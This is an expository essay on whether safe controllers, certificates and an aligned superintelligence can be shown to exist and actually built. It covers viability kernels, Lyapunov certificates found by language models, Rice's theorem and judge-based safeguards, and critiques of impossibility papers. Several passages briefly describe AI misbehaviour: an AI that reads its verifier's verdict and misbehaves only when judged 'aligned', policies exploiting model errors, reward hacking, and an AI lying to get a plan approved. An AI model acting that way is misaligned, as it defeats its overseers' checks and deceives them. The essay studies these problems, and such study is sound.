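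*Unbounded analysis* defends the method with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and argued correctly that a person was hiding inside. But he also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no particular move in chess has to follow from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game. No computer could run it, and another 47 years passed before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Still, Shannon understood what kind of work a chess program has to do, which Poe did not, and someone who can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power can't solve it with less.

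The page also warns that a solution of this kind can assume away the difficulty. For example, an AI system could check its successor by simulating it exactly, but only if the system is larger than its successor. This solution therefore fails for any system that builds something more capable than itself.

Critics reply that a method that needs infinite resources may have nothing in common with one that works. For example, one can sort a list by trying every possible order until one is correct. A list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, but merge sort needs at most 69 comparisons and uses no part of the exhaustive search. Similarly, AIXI specifies an extremely capable agent in a few lines, but developers built today's capable AI systems by training large neural networks, not by approximating AIXI. The chess example is convincing partly because Deep Blue did search a tree of moves, which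 nobody could have been sure of in 1950.

Ten years after logical induction was introduced, the critics have the stronger argument so far. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that engineers would one day relate practical approximations to an ideal reasoner with known properties, as some machine-learning methods relate to Bayesian inference. Theorists have since applied the idea of competing traders to decision-making, but no major AI system forms its beliefs this way, and the debate safety case doesn't use it. Soares and Yudkowsky have also changed course. According to a comment on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, they think humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. That view is about alignment as a whole and doesn't count against the theorems.

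*Logical Induction* showed that a computable reasoner can, in principle, have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without running into the liar paradox. It had been reasonable to suspect otherwise, but that suspicion was wrong in the same way as Poe's. Still, the comparison with Shannon makes logical induction look more practical than it is. Shannon's 1950 paper also described a program that people could build, which looked a few moves ahead and judged positions by counting pieces. The closest equivalent in *Logical Induction* is a suggestion to admit only faster traders, but the algorithm would still search for prices by brute force.

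## Safe policies in control and reinforcement learning

A logical inductor's guarantees hold only from some unknown day onwards, but a system that must never fail, such as a car's brakes, needs guarantees that hold from the start. Control engineers describe a system by its state, for example its position and speed, and mark some states as forbidden. A policy is a rule that chooses each action based on what the controller has observed so far. The viability kernel is the set of all states from which some policy can keep the system out of the forbidden states for ever.

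### Computing the kernel by deletion

Suppose a car drives towards a wall. Its distance from the wall is 0 to 5 metres and its speed is 0 to 3 metres per step, which gives 24 states. At each step the controller raises the speed by 1, lowers it by 1 or keeps it, and the car then moves that many metres. The following procedure finds the kernel:

1. Delete every state from which all actions hit the wall. A car at speed 3 can slow only to 2, so it hits the wall from 0 or 1 metres. A car at speed 2 hits it from 0 metres.
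2. Delete every state from which each action either hits the wall or leads to a deleted state. At speed 3 and 2 metres, braking leads to speed 2 at 0 metres, which step 1 deleted.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing. Here the next round is the last, because a car at speed 3 and 3 metres can brake to speed 2 at 1 metre, then to speed 1 at 0 metres, and then stop.

The 20 remaining states are the kernel, and any action that leads from one of them to another is safe. Each round except the last deletes at least one state, so the procedure must halt. It determines whether a safe policy exists, produces one, and identifies the four states from which no policy is safe. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) describes the same algorithm and notes that it halts on any finite set of states.

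A similar result holds when actions have uncertain effects. A Markov decision process specifies, for each state and action, a reward and the probabilities of the possible next states. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, such as damage, and a limit on its long-run average. Let μ(s,a) be the fraction of time the system spends in state s taking action a. The best policy comes from a linear program:

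maximise the sum of μ(s,a) × reward(s,a), subject to the sum of μ(s,a) × cost(s,a) ≤ limit.

Further linear constraints require the fractions to add up to 1 and the system to enter each state as often as it leaves. In state s, the policy picks action a with probability proportional to μ(s,a). According to *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020), this works when the transition probabilities are known and every policy leads the system into a single group of recurring states.

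For example, suppose a delivery van earns 3 per trip on a fast road, where it has a 2% chance of an accident, and 1 per trip on a slow road, where it has none. If the limit on accident risk is 0.5% per trip, the best policy takes the fast road on a quarter of trips, chosen at random, and earns 1.5 on average. If no policy could meet the limit, the software would report that the constraints have no solution. But the limit applies only to the average, so the van may still crash on its first trip.

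### Too many states, or too little information

Real positions and speeds are continuous, so the standard method divides them into cells. A robot arm with five joints has ten dimensions, an angle and a speed for each joint. With 100 cells per dimension, the grid has 10^20 cells. Storing one bit for each would take 12.5 billion gigabytes, and a computer that checked a billion cells a second would need about 3,200 years for a single round of deletions. *VBOC* (2023), a paper on robot arms, calls computing viability kernels extremely challenging unless both the dynamics and the constraints are linear.

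A grid can also give wrong answers. If it rounds a distance of 2.9 metres up to 3, it classifies a car at speed 3 as safe, although the car will hit the wall. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that standard kernel algorithms can make this kind of mistake at any finite resolution. Its own method can only err by classifying safe states as unsafe, but it still needs a grid.

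Hidden information makes safe policies much harder to compute. Suppose fog hides the distance to the wall. The controller can track the set of states the car might be in, and engineers can run the deletion procedure on these sets, but 24 states have about 16.8 million subsets. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) lists the complexity of such questions. Finding a policy that is certain to stay safe takes linear time with full observation but is EXPTIME-complete with partial observation. Unlike the hardness results for equilibria, this proves without further assumptions that the problem takes exponential time in the worst case.

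With partial observation, the problem becomes unsolvable in general if the requirement is relaxed to staying safe for ever with a probability above 99%. No algorithm can decide for every system whether a policy that meets this requirement exists. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Tracol (2011), in *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words*, prove this even for controllers that observe nothing, whose policies are just fixed sequences of actions.

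The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle with a list of pairs of strings. The solver must choose a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, so that the first strings joined together spell the same text as the second strings. No algorithm can tell for every list whether this is possible. One four-state system stores the text from the first strings as a number in its state probabilities, and another does the same for the second strings. Each action stands for a pair and adds digits to both numbers. The two systems have the same probability of staying safe exactly when the two texts agree, so an algorithm that could answer questions about these probabilities could also solve the puzzle.

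Engineers can build only controllers with finite memory, but Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, explain that the threshold question remains undecidable under that restriction. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) states that the question becomes decidable, though NP-complete, for deterministic controllers whose memory size is fixed in advance. An engineer could therefore try controllers with one memory state, then two, and so on, and calculate each one's failure probability by solving linear equations. This search is sure to halt only if a good enough controller exists, so an existence proof for the particular system would be valuable.

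### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Engineers can often prove that a system is safe without computing the whole kernel. They look for a certificate, which is extra data that makes the claim checkable. One kind of certificate is a barrier function B, which assigns a number to every state. For a system that moves in steps, it must meet three conditions:

- B is at most 0 at every starting state.
- B is above 0 at every forbidden state.
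- B never increases from one step to the next.

*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) includes an example simple enough to check by hand. Each step moves the system from (x, y) to (−0.01y, 0.01x). The system starts with x between 0.1 and 0.4 and y between 0.1 and 0.55. The forbidden region has x between 0.45 and 0.5 and y between 0.6 and 1. The barrier function is B = x² + y² − 0.5. Its highest value in the starting region is 0.16 + 0.3025 − 0.5 = −0.0375, and its lowest value in the forbidden region is 0.2025 + 0.36 − 0.5 = 0.0625. Every step divides x² + y² by 10,000, so B never increases. B therefore stays negative, which proves without any simulation that the system never enters the forbidden region.

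A Lyapunov function V certifies that a system is stable, here meaning that it returns to a resting point after any disturbance. V is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path, much as friction drains the energy of a swinging pendulum. V can also prove safety, because a system that starts where V is at most 5 never reaches a state where V is above 5.

Aleksandr Lyapunov showed in 1892 that a system is stable if it has what is now called a Lyapunov function, V. In the twentieth century, mathematicians proved converse theorems showing that every suitably stable system has such a function. An engineer with a stable system can therefore search for V knowing that it exists. But a typical converse proof defines V at each point by adding up how far the system will be from rest over its entire future, and an engineer who could calculate that would hardly need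 V. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, note that the converse theorems give little practical help in finding V, except for simple classes such as linear systems.

### A stable system without a polynomial certificate

To search for V by computer, engineers have to assume a form for it, commonly a polynomial of fixed degree. The software then looks for coefficients that make both V and its rate of decrease sums of squares, so neither can be negative. This is a convex optimisation problem that standard methods solve efficiently for small systems.

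In 2011 Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo showed that this search can fail for a stable system however high the degree. Their example has two variables, whose rates of change are

x′ = −x + xy and y′ = −y.

The system is stable because V = log(1 + x²) + y² is a Lyapunov function for it. No polynomial works because x can grow exponentially in the starting value of y. From x = 1 and y = k, the exact solution given in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) reaches y = 1 and x = e^(k−1)/k at time log k. With k = 10, x reaches about 810 before it starts to fall.

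V must be lower at the later point than at the starting point. If V is a polynomial, its value at the starting point (1, k) grows only as some power of k. Its value at the later point grows at least in proportion to x, and therefore exponentially in k, because a Lyapunov function for the whole plane must increase without limit in every direction. For large enough k, V would rise along the path, which is a contradiction. The working V avoids this because its logarithm grows slowly. With k = 10, it falls from about 100.7 to 14.4.

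Ahmadi and Parrilo conjectured that a polynomial Lyapunov function exists for every stable homogeneous system, in which every term has the same degree. Liu and Fitzsimmons disproved this in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) with a cubic system in two variables, and checked the proof in Lean. Every stable homogeneous system, including theirs, does have a Lyapunov function that is a ratio of two polynomials, so an engineer can still succeed by extending the search to such ratios.

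The conjecture mattered because, for any fixed degree, an algorithm can decide whether a polynomial Lyapunov function exists. A theorem that guaranteed such a function and gave a computable bound on its degree would therefore provide a method for deciding stability. In 1974 Vladimir Arnold asked whether any such method exists for polynomial systems, and the question is still open.

### Learning to find certificates

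Since 2024, researchers have used language models to guess the form of a certificate. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to read a system's equations and write down a Lyapunov function V. They had no general method for solving example problems to train it on, so they generated random functions V and built systems for which these were Lyapunov functions. On random polynomial systems with two to five equations, the best earlier tool succeeded in 2.1% of cases and the transformer in 10.1%. Both rates are low partly because many random systems are unstable and have no Lyapunov function. On a test set of solvable systems, the transformer succeeded in 84% of cases, while master's students who had taken a course on the subject solved 9% of a sample of these problems.

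Taheri and colleagues used general-purpose language models to find barrier functions, along with controllers where the system needed one. A program tests each candidate at 5,000 sampled points and then passes it to an SMT solver, which searches for a state that violates a condition and can often prove that none exists. If either check finds a violation, the language model receives it and tries again. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of 100 problems from a single prompt and 90 with this loop.

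*SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) uses a small language model to propose only the terms of V, such as x² or x times e^x, and convex optimisation to find their coefficients. This method succeeded on 326 of 600 generated systems and 92 of 109 systems from the control literature, compared with 141 and 41 for the 2024 transformer.

These success rates depend on how strictly the researchers check the candidates. Some tools ignore a small region around the resting point or replace a cosine with a polynomial approximation. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) requires an exact proof of every condition, either from an SMT solver or in Lean. Of 19 certificates that earlier tools had accepted, only 11 passed this stricter check, while four failed and four gave inconclusive results. In one of the paper's own examples, the solvers proved three conditions but ran out of time on the fourth, which involved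 a cosine over an unbounded region. A language model then proved that condition in Lean on the third attempt.

| Study | Test systems | Success rate | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfarano and colleagues | Random polynomial | 10.1% | Sums of squares or SMT solver |
| Alfarano and colleagues | Random non-polynomial | 12.7% | Numerical search and SMT solver |
| Taheri and colleagues | 100 benchmark problems | 90% | Sampling, then SMT solver |
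| Cao and colleagues | 105 benchmark problems | 77% | SMT or Lean proof of each condition |
| Fu and colleagues | 600 generated systems | 54% | Formal and numerical checks |
| Fu and colleagues | 109 published systems | 84% | Formal and numerical checks |

The rows use different test systems, so they don't show which method is best. In all of them, a language model proposes certificates and an exact check verifies them, so a bad guess wastes time but can't make a false certificate pass. A failed search proves little, because the system may be unstable, its certificate may have a form that the search doesn't cover, or the model may have missed it.

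The systems are also small. Only 25 of Cao and colleagues' 105 problems have five or more dimensions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) acknowledges that the amount of computation its verifier needs grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) offers a partial remedy by building the check into the training of a neural barrier function. If the training loss reaches zero, the function is valid by construction, and the amount of computation grows only polynomially.

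### The policy of doing nothing

Critics of existence results can fairly question the value of proving that a safe policy exists if that policy might be to do nothing. For example, a parked car never hits a wall, so a safe policy trivially exists for it.

Doing nothing isn't always safe. A car 3 metres from a wall and moving at speed 3 crashes within two steps if its controller holds the speed, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Even where inaction is safe, this may be hard to confirm. Ahmadi and Parrilo prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a polynomial system has a controller that makes it stable. In the systems they construct for the proof, if any controller works, then so does the one that never acts, so the only difficulty is checking whether that one works.

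The objection does succeed against bare existence claims. Anyone who says that a safe system exists, or that an aligned superintelligence must exist, also has to say what the system should accomplish. Control theory has ways to include such a goal. A constrained Markov decision process maximises reward within the safety limit. A safety filter based on the viability kernel lets any other controller pursue a goal and overrides it only when its next action would take the system out of the kernel.

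But adding a goal can make the existence question much harder. Latha and colleagues give an example with partial observation. An algorithm can decide whether there are policies that stay safe with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but the question becomes undecidable if the policies must instead reach a target with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

### The model and the world

All these guarantees concern a mathematical model. The car's kernel is correct if the brakes always work. If they fail once when the car is 3 metres from the wall at speed 3, the car hits the wall, even though that state was in the kernel and the calculation was correct.

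Engineers can allow for known uncertainties by treating them as moves by an opponent. Suppose the brakes may fail, but never twice in a row. A car at speed 3 may then travel 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 metres before it stops, so it needs 9 metres instead of 3. If the brakes may fail at every step, only a car that is already stationary is safe. Adding a possibility to the model can shrink the kernel but never enlarge it, so a cautious enough model may leave doing nothing as the only safe policy.

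Some guarantees are less sensitive to errors in the model than others. Whether a policy stays safe with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, so small errors in their probabilities don't matter. A claim of 99.9% safety also depends on those probabilities. Neither guarantee holds if the model leaves out something that can happen, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

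*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to supply a safety guarantee before deployment, based on a mathematical model of the world. The main difficulty is that a verifier would check the AI system against that model but can't check whether the model matches the world. Evidence for the model has to come from observation and experiment.

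For a robot arm or an insulin pump, engineers can measure how far the model's predictions are from reality and include that margin in the proof. A proof about an AI agent that negotiates with people and writes software would need a model of people and software, and engineers don't know how to reliably bound the errors of such a model. Optimisation makes this worse because a policy may score well by exploiting the model's mistakes, and a more capable system will find more of them.

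The objection limits the programme but doesn't defeat it, because other evidence of safety also relies on assumptions about the world. A developer who tests a system, for example, assumes that deployment will resemble the tests. With an explicit model, others can at least see the assumptions and challenge them, and developers can monitor whether events match the model's predictions and switch to a simple fallback when they don't. The fallback's safety can't depend on the model that has just failed. For a warehouse robot, the policy of doing nothing is usually a good enough fallback, but an aircraft needs one that can land it.

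## The argument that an aligned superintelligence must exist

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything, and it is aligned if it acts as people want. Some sceptics think an aligned superintelligence is impossible, even in principle. In 2024 an opponent of this view offered a non-constructive proof that such a system must exist. The proof assumes only that everything relevant is finite, so it needs no detailed model of the world.

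### A table that acts in the best way

The argument has five steps:

1. An AI system receives a finite number of bits as observations and sends out a finite number of bits as actions. Physics supports this, because a limited region of space can hold only a limited amount of information.
2. There are therefore only finitely many ways of assigning an action to every possible observation.
3. Each way of acting leads to some outcome, and in a finite collection of outcomes at least one is as good as any other.
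4. A lookup table can act in this best way. It has one row for each possible observation, and the row gives the action to take.
5. A finite circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can reproduce any such table. So there exists a computation that brings about the best achievable outcome.

With two-bit observations and one-bit actions, a table has four rows, and there are 16 possible tables. With 1,000-bit observations, enough for 125 characters of text, a table has 2^1,000 rows, or about 10^301. Storing that table at one row per atom would take the atoms of about 10^221 observable universes.

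The circuit is shallow but just as large as the table. Checking whether a 1,000-bit input matches a given row takes ten layers of two-input AND gates, and combining the results for all the rows takes about 1,000 layers of OR gates. The first layer alone can have more gates than the table has rows. A smaller circuit might do the same job, but the argument gives no reason to expect one. Nearly all tables have no description much shorter than themselves, by the same counting argument that shows most strings are incompressible.

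The proponent's second argument is more persuasive. A program that imitated a team of human advisers closely enough could bring about whatever the team could through its advice. Human brains are finite and fit in a room, so the program might be small enough to build. But this argument guarantees only a system as good as the advisers, and nobody knows which advisers would be good enough.

### Replies to the argument

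Critics accept that some computation leads to the best outcome, but deny that it must be a superintelligence. Suppose the best of the 16 small tables is the one that always outputs 0. It satisfies every step of the argument, but nobody would call it intelligent. A sceptic who thinks superintelligence leads to disaster will expect the best achievable future to contain none. The proponent answers that anything that achieves the best possible outcome counts as a superintelligence, since nobody could want more from it, but this changes what the sceptic meant by the word. To refute the sceptic, the proof would have to show that some system leads to good outcomes and also has a property such as outperforming every human at every task.

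Another objection is that people care more about a process that stays safe along the way than about a good end state. The proponent replies that the same argument works for whole histories. The table then needs a row for every possible sequence of observations, which makes it much larger but still finite. This reply works for any fixed period, but without an end date it can fail because there may be no best way of acting. For example, if an agent can press a button only once, and pressing it on day n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n, waiting another day always gives a larger reward.

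Even over a fixed period, the best possible history may not be a good one. Perhaps every future with a superintelligence carries a high risk of disaster, while some futures without one don't. The proponent replies that nobody should blame an AI system for failing to do the impossible, and adds that a system better than people at everything must also be better at holding back. One critic found this informal point more convincing than the proof. It suggests that a superintelligence could avoid making the world worse, though it might not do so.

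Step 3 also assumes that people rank outcomes consistently. If a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no outcome is best. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values conflict, change over time and may shift under the influence of AI systems. The proponent treats this as a separate problem because they define alignment as turning a given ranking into actions.

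A sympathetic reader sketched a constructive version that starts with a superintelligence able to predict accurately how a fair sample of people would judge each possible future. The system lowers the scores of futures it is uncertain about and aims for the one with the highest remaining score. A critic compared this to hiring a childminder. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 local candidates is fairly safe, but choosing the highest-scoring arrangement of matter that fits in a two-metre cube would probably find something that scores well because of errors in the scoring. The reader proposed penalising uncertainty more heavily as the search grows. That may help, but it requires a system that can judge its own uncertainty, which the reader assumes from the start.

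The argument refutes the claim that aligned AI is logically impossible. If a group of people could reach a good future through their own decisions, a machine could in principle make the same decisions. Anyone who calls aligned AI impossible must therefore point to a relevant difference between machines and people, such as how developers build machines or what happens when machines rewrite themselves.

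### Rice's theorem and systems built from proven parts

Many impossibility arguments rely on Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no general test can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Never printing a forbidden message is one such property. The theorem does not apply to properties of the code itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of having a description with at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting.

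The proof uses the halting problem. For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q and prints a forbidden message if Q ever stops. A perfect checker for forbidden messages would then reveal whether Q stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion with a diagonal argument like the one against perfect predictors. In it, an AI model runs the supposed verifier on its own code and misbehaves only if the verdict is "aligned".

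According to the theorem, every checker fails on some program. But no single program makes every checker fail, because either the trivial checker that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "unsafe" is right about it. That doesn't help anyone who doesn't know which one is right, but many particular programs also have real safety proofs, such as a program that prints "hello" and stops.

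Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building systems from parts with proven properties, using operations that preserve those properties. For example, a one-layer neural network always finishes its calculation, and adding a layer preserves this, so every network with finitely many layers finishes too. A few proofs can cover infinitely many systems this way.

If a network always halts, a program can decide whether it is aligned by trying every input, but an input of L bits has 2^L possible values. Melo and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. A judge function checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a fixed output that the judge accepts. The combined system therefore satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the network does. This guarantee is constructive and requires one extra calculation per output.

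It also shifts the whole difficulty to building the judge. Nobody has written a function that recognises harm, and a judge that sees one output at a time can approve ten commands that are harmful only in combination. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent running a halting model in a loop may never halt. A step counter solves this by forcing the agent to stop. They also suggest a penalty that grows with running time until it outweighs any reward, but this only gives the system a reason to stop.

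Real computers have finite memory, so in theory all their properties are decidable. One megabit of memory allows 2^1,000,000 states, but Melo and colleagues suggest limiting systems to around 2^80. A machine that ran a billion billion tests a second would finish 2^80 tests in two weeks.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that halting makes a fixed system checkable but guarantees nothing once the system modifies itself. No algorithm can decide, for every system and every kind of modification, whether the system will still be safe after its next change. But this is Rice's theorem applied to modifications, and it too rules out only a universal method. If a system can rewrite its network but can't change the judge or the step counter, the guarantee holds after every rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita is right that such restrictions sacrifice generality, but a developer may be willing to accept that.

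### Are safe systems too rare to find?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that nobody could find a safe policy even if one existed. Its central theorem states that policies that are safe by a fixed margin ε occupy zero volume in the space of a neural network's weights, like a line on a sheet of paper. A randomly chosen policy therefore has no chance of being safe.

The proof's conclusion is that there are unsafe policies arbitrarily close to every safe one, because nudging a safe policy's weights in a certain direction reduces its margin. But according to the same proof, the margin varies continuously with the weights, which implies the opposite. If a policy's margin is greater than ε, all sufficiently close policies are safe too, and together they fill a positive volume. For example, suppose a network has a single weight w and a margin of 1 − |w|, and safety requires a margin of at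 least 0.1. Every w from −0.9 to 0.9 is then safe, and starting from w = 0.5, the weight has to change by more than 0.4 before the policy becomes unsafe.

Another theorem states that training almost never reaches the safe set. It assumes as an axiom that the set's dimension is lower than that of the weight space by more than one, but this needed proof. A random curve would usually miss such a set, just as it would usually miss a thin wire in a room. The theorem also assumes that training behaves like a random curve, although training is directed toward lower loss. Gradient descent on x² + y², for example, approaches the single point x = y = 0 from any starting point in the plane.

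Yao also counts policies. There are 65,536 ways to answer yes or no to each of the 16 four-bit inputs, and the paper assumes only one of these policies is safe. If only three inputs required a particular answer for safety, 8,192 policies would be safe. Even if safe policies were rare, that wouldn't show they are hard to build. Of all functions that take two two-bit numbers and return three bits, only one in 2^48, or about 280 trillion, adds correctly, yet engineers have no trouble building adders.

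Yao extends the results from perfect to nearly perfect safety by treating the policies with a larger permitted error as a subset of those with a smaller one. This is backwards, since every policy that errs at most 0.1% of the time also errs at most 1% of the time. The paper's experiment also contradicts the claim that safe policies have zero volume. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372%) met the safety threshold.

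The result on verification is sounder. Yao turns a logical formula with m variables into a policy that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true, so the policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is always true. Deciding this is coNP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems for which every "no" has a quick proof, in this case an unsafe input. The proof covers error tolerances below 2^−m, a range that shrinks as m grows. It covers a tolerance of one in a billion only up to m = 29, and a computer could try all 537 million inputs of a policy that size, although Yao says that this tolerance is in the hard range for any sufficiently complex system.

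For larger tolerances, developers can estimate the failure rate by random testing. Yao replies that a capable system seeks out rare failures instead of encountering them by chance. This is a good reason to want worst-case guarantees, but it doesn't show that a system designed to be checkable is hard to check. Großmann cites Yao's result in arguing that alignment can't be solved, but concedes that such worst-case results don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

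### Bounds on reaching agreement

Both the lookup-table argument and *The Alignment Trap* leave out how much work alignment would take for a given problem. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) calculates this in a mathematical model where N agents, some human and some AI, assess M objectives. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents start with different information and different probabilities for the states. They count as aligned if, with probability above 1 − δ, their expected scores for each objective differ by at most ε.

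Suppose a person and a robot need to agree on how risky a plan is. The person reports an expected score. The robot knows what the person would have reported in each state, so it rules out every state in which the report would have been different. It then replies with its own updated estimate, and the person rules out states and replies in the same way. Each message can only narrow the set of possible states.

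An earlier version, Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), proves that two agents with one objective can agree after on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. D is about 1,000 if a state is described by ten bits, but about 10^30 if it is described by 100 bits. Agents who start with the same probabilities avoid the D term and need only about 1,000 messages, but Nayebi considers that assumption too strong for people and AI systems.

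The 2026 paper also proves a lower bound that applies no matter how rational the agents are or how much computing power they have. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to M × N² × log(1/ε). Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and that people have to agree on fewer objectives or rank them.

That conclusion depends on the number of objectives. With one person, one AI system, 10,000 objectives and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 270,000 bits, or 33 kilobytes, leaving out an unspecified constant. The bound becomes impractically large if almost every state needs its own objective, because the number of objectives, M, is then about as large as the number of states, D.

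Agents with limited computing power also have to learn about the states by sampling, which easily misses rare ones. If a disastrous state has a probability of one in a million, 100,000 samples have about a 90% chance of missing it. Nayebi argues that in large state spaces this makes some reward hacking inevitable, where a system scores well without doing what people want. The paper therefore recommends concentrating oversight on safety-critical cases instead of covering all cases evenly.

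Alongside these limits, Nayebi gives explicit algorithms for reaching agreement and calls them "achievability certificates". They are worth more than a bare existence proof because they give a procedure, its assumptions and the resources it requires. If it requires too much, a developer can see that the requirement depends on D and look for a task with fewer relevant states. Theorists can compare the algorithms with the lower bounds to see how much improvement is still possible, as engineers did with channel capacity.

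The algorithms may still be impractical. In one example with computationally limited agents, the resources required exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe. Agreement also doesn't guarantee safety, since a person and an AI system can agree that a plan is harmless and both be wrong. Although the model allows for noisy messages, it assumes the agents want to cooperate, so its guarantees don't cover an AI system that lies to get its plan approved.

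## Robust neural networks that exist but that training does not find

The lookup-table argument has a close relative in machine learning. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that some neural network comes as close as anyone likes to any given continuous function, provided the inputs stay within a bounded region. In the version that Bastounis and colleagues use, this holds whenever the neurons apply a continuous function that isn't a polynomial. (With polynomials, networks of a fixed depth could only produce polynomials of limited degree.)

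The network may be enormous. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) explain the intuition in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*: a neuron can approximate a step, one step minus another makes a bump, and enough bumps of the right heights can approximate any curve. In one dimension, a hundred bumps may be enough. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and even splitting each number's range in two divides the space of images into 2^3,072 cells, or about 10^925. The theorem also doesn't bound the number of training examples or provide a way to find the weights, so a developer who knows that a good network exists still doesn't know whether training will find it.

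### Tiny changes that flip the answer

A classifier is unstable at an input if a tiny change to that input flips its answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows one for ResNet-56, a standard image network, on a picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 images in ten classes. The network scored the correct class 10.2 points above the next-highest class, yet a change of length 0.07 eliminated that lead. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, 0.07 is about a third of one brightness level on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Random noise rarely flips the answer unless it is much larger, so ordinary testing can easily miss the problem.

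### Stripes that defeat every network of a fixed size

In the problems that Bastounis and colleagues study, fixing a network's size in advance forces a choice between accuracy and stability.

Each input is a pair of numbers (x, y), and the correct label depends only on x. The values of x from 0 to 1 are divided into stripes labelled alternately 0 and 1, which get narrower as x approaches 0. The example uses 1,000 inputs, one from each of 1,000 neighbouring stripes. Inputs labelled 0 have y = 0, and inputs labelled 1 have y = δ, a tiny positive number. A network can get every label right by ignoring x and multiplying y by 1/δ.

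Subtracting δ from y in the inputs labelled 1 leaves their correct labels unchanged but puts all 1,000 inputs on one line. A ReLU neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so along this line the output of any network with a single layer of 100 ReLU neurons consists of straight pieces with at most 100 bends. If we group the inputs into 333 separate runs of three neighbours, at least 233 of the runs contain no bend. To label a run correctly, the output must be high at the middle input and low at both ends, or the reverse. A straight line can't do this, so the network gets at least one input wrong in each of these 233 runs.

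If the network was accurate before the shift, it still classifies the inputs labelled 0 correctly, because they haven't moved. The mistakes must therefore all be among the 500 inputs labelled 1, and a single tiny shift makes the network misclassify at least 233 of them. A larger network can avoid this by using x alone. It needs two neurons for each of the 999 gaps between neighbouring inputs, or 1,998 in all.

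The full theorem covers networks with any fixed number of layers and neurons, and randomly drawn data, once there is enough data for the network's size. More data therefore makes the instability worse. Adversarial training can't help either, because a network of that size can become stable only by becoming less accurate.

The theorem no longer applies if a developer enlarges the network as the data grow. But the trained network may still rely on y, which gives a simpler rule than 1,000 stripes. Bastounis and colleagues think trained networks are unstable because they learn a feature that predicts the label well but is itself unstable.

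The paper presents the theorem as an explanation of why deep learning is unstable in general, which is a broader claim than the proof supports. The thousandth stripe is only about a millionth wide, so even the ideal network can't tolerate changes much larger than that. The proof doesn't show that photographs resemble these stripes, or that ResNet-56 fails for the same reason.

### A best network that no algorithm can compute

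The second theorem uses the same inputs to show that some networks exist but no algorithm can compute them with a success rate above one half. If δ is positive, a network of the fixed size can match every label. If δ is zero, every such network is off by at least 1/2 on some input. An algorithm can read δ to any finite number of digits, but if they are all zeros, it must eventually answer without having determined whether δ is zero or positive. The right outputs in the two cases differ by at least 1/2 for some input, so any answer is off by at least 1/4 in one of them. A randomised algorithm can only guess between the cases, so it can't guarantee a success rate above one half.

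Equations in whole numbers avoid this difficulty because their coefficients are known exactly. For example, the smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 in positive whole numbers is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A blind search for it is slow, but substitution confirms that these values solve the equation. Even so, Bastounis and colleagues note that for infinitely many such equations, the standard axioms do not settle whether a solution exists.

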